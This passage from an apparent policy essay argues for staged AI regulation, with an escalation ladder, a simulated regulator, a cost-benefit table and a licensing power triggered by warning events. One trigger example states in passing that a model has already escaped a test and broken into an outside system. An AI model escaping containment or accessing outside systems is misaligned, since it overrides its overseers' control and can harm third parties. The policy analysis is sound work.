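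The ladder suits offences that a regulator can tolerate being repeated, such as incomplete register entries. It is dangerous when the first offence could be catastrophic, and it can also be too slow. The simulated regulator in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* has a similar ladder, from voluntary commitments through public advice, compulsory disclosure and audits to sanctions. In the runs that use language models, it normally has to wait three months between measures. Climbing from the bottom to the top would therefore take a year, during which a leading model might be replaced three times. The simulation lets the regulator skip the ladder after a critical incident. A real authority should be able to skip it before an incident, for instance when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that has failed a test for dangerous abilities.

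### Starting light or preparing early

Legislators can introduce the tiers in stages. The case for starting with registration and incident reports is that they cost little and supply evidence for stricter rules. A licence written too early may require the wrong tests, and firms that have learned to pass them will resist any change. The EU wrote its duties for high-risk systems before the technical standards existed and has since postponed those duties, which supports some of this caution.

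The case against waiting depends on how fast the danger grows and how long it takes to build an authority. Suppose dangerous models would cause $2 billion of harm this year, and the figure triples every year. Review still costs $4.95 billion a year and prevents half of the harm.

| Year | Harm without review | Harm prevented | Gain or loss from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $1 billion | −$3.95 billion |
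| 2 | $6 billion | $3 billion | −$1.95 billion |
| 3 | $18 billion | $9 billion | +$4.05 billion |
| 4 | $54 billion | $27 billion | +$22.05 billion |

Review would cost more than it saves until the third year. But if hiring staff and developing tests takes two years, legislators must start in the first year, when critics can correctly object that review is not yet worthwhile. If legislators wait until the third year for proof, reviews will begin in the fifth, and the country will have lost $26.1 billion of benefits.

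Preparing costs much less than reviewing. If the staff and tests cost $200 million a year for two years, legislators would spend $400 million to avoid a possible loss of $26.1 billion. That is worthwhile if the chance of harm growing this fast is more than about 1.5 per cent. The growth rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but preparing would be worth the cost even if such fast growth were quite unlikely.

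A legislature could therefore impose only light duties now, fund examiners, and pass a licensing power that takes effect only after a stated event. The event should be one that comes before a disaster, such as a model passing an agreed threshold for helping novices make a pathogen, or a model escaping a test and breaking into an outside system, which has already happened. Critics of licensing will reasonably suspect that an agency with an unused power will look for reasons to use it. An expiry date on the power would help, and so would requiring an outside body to confirm that the event has occurred.
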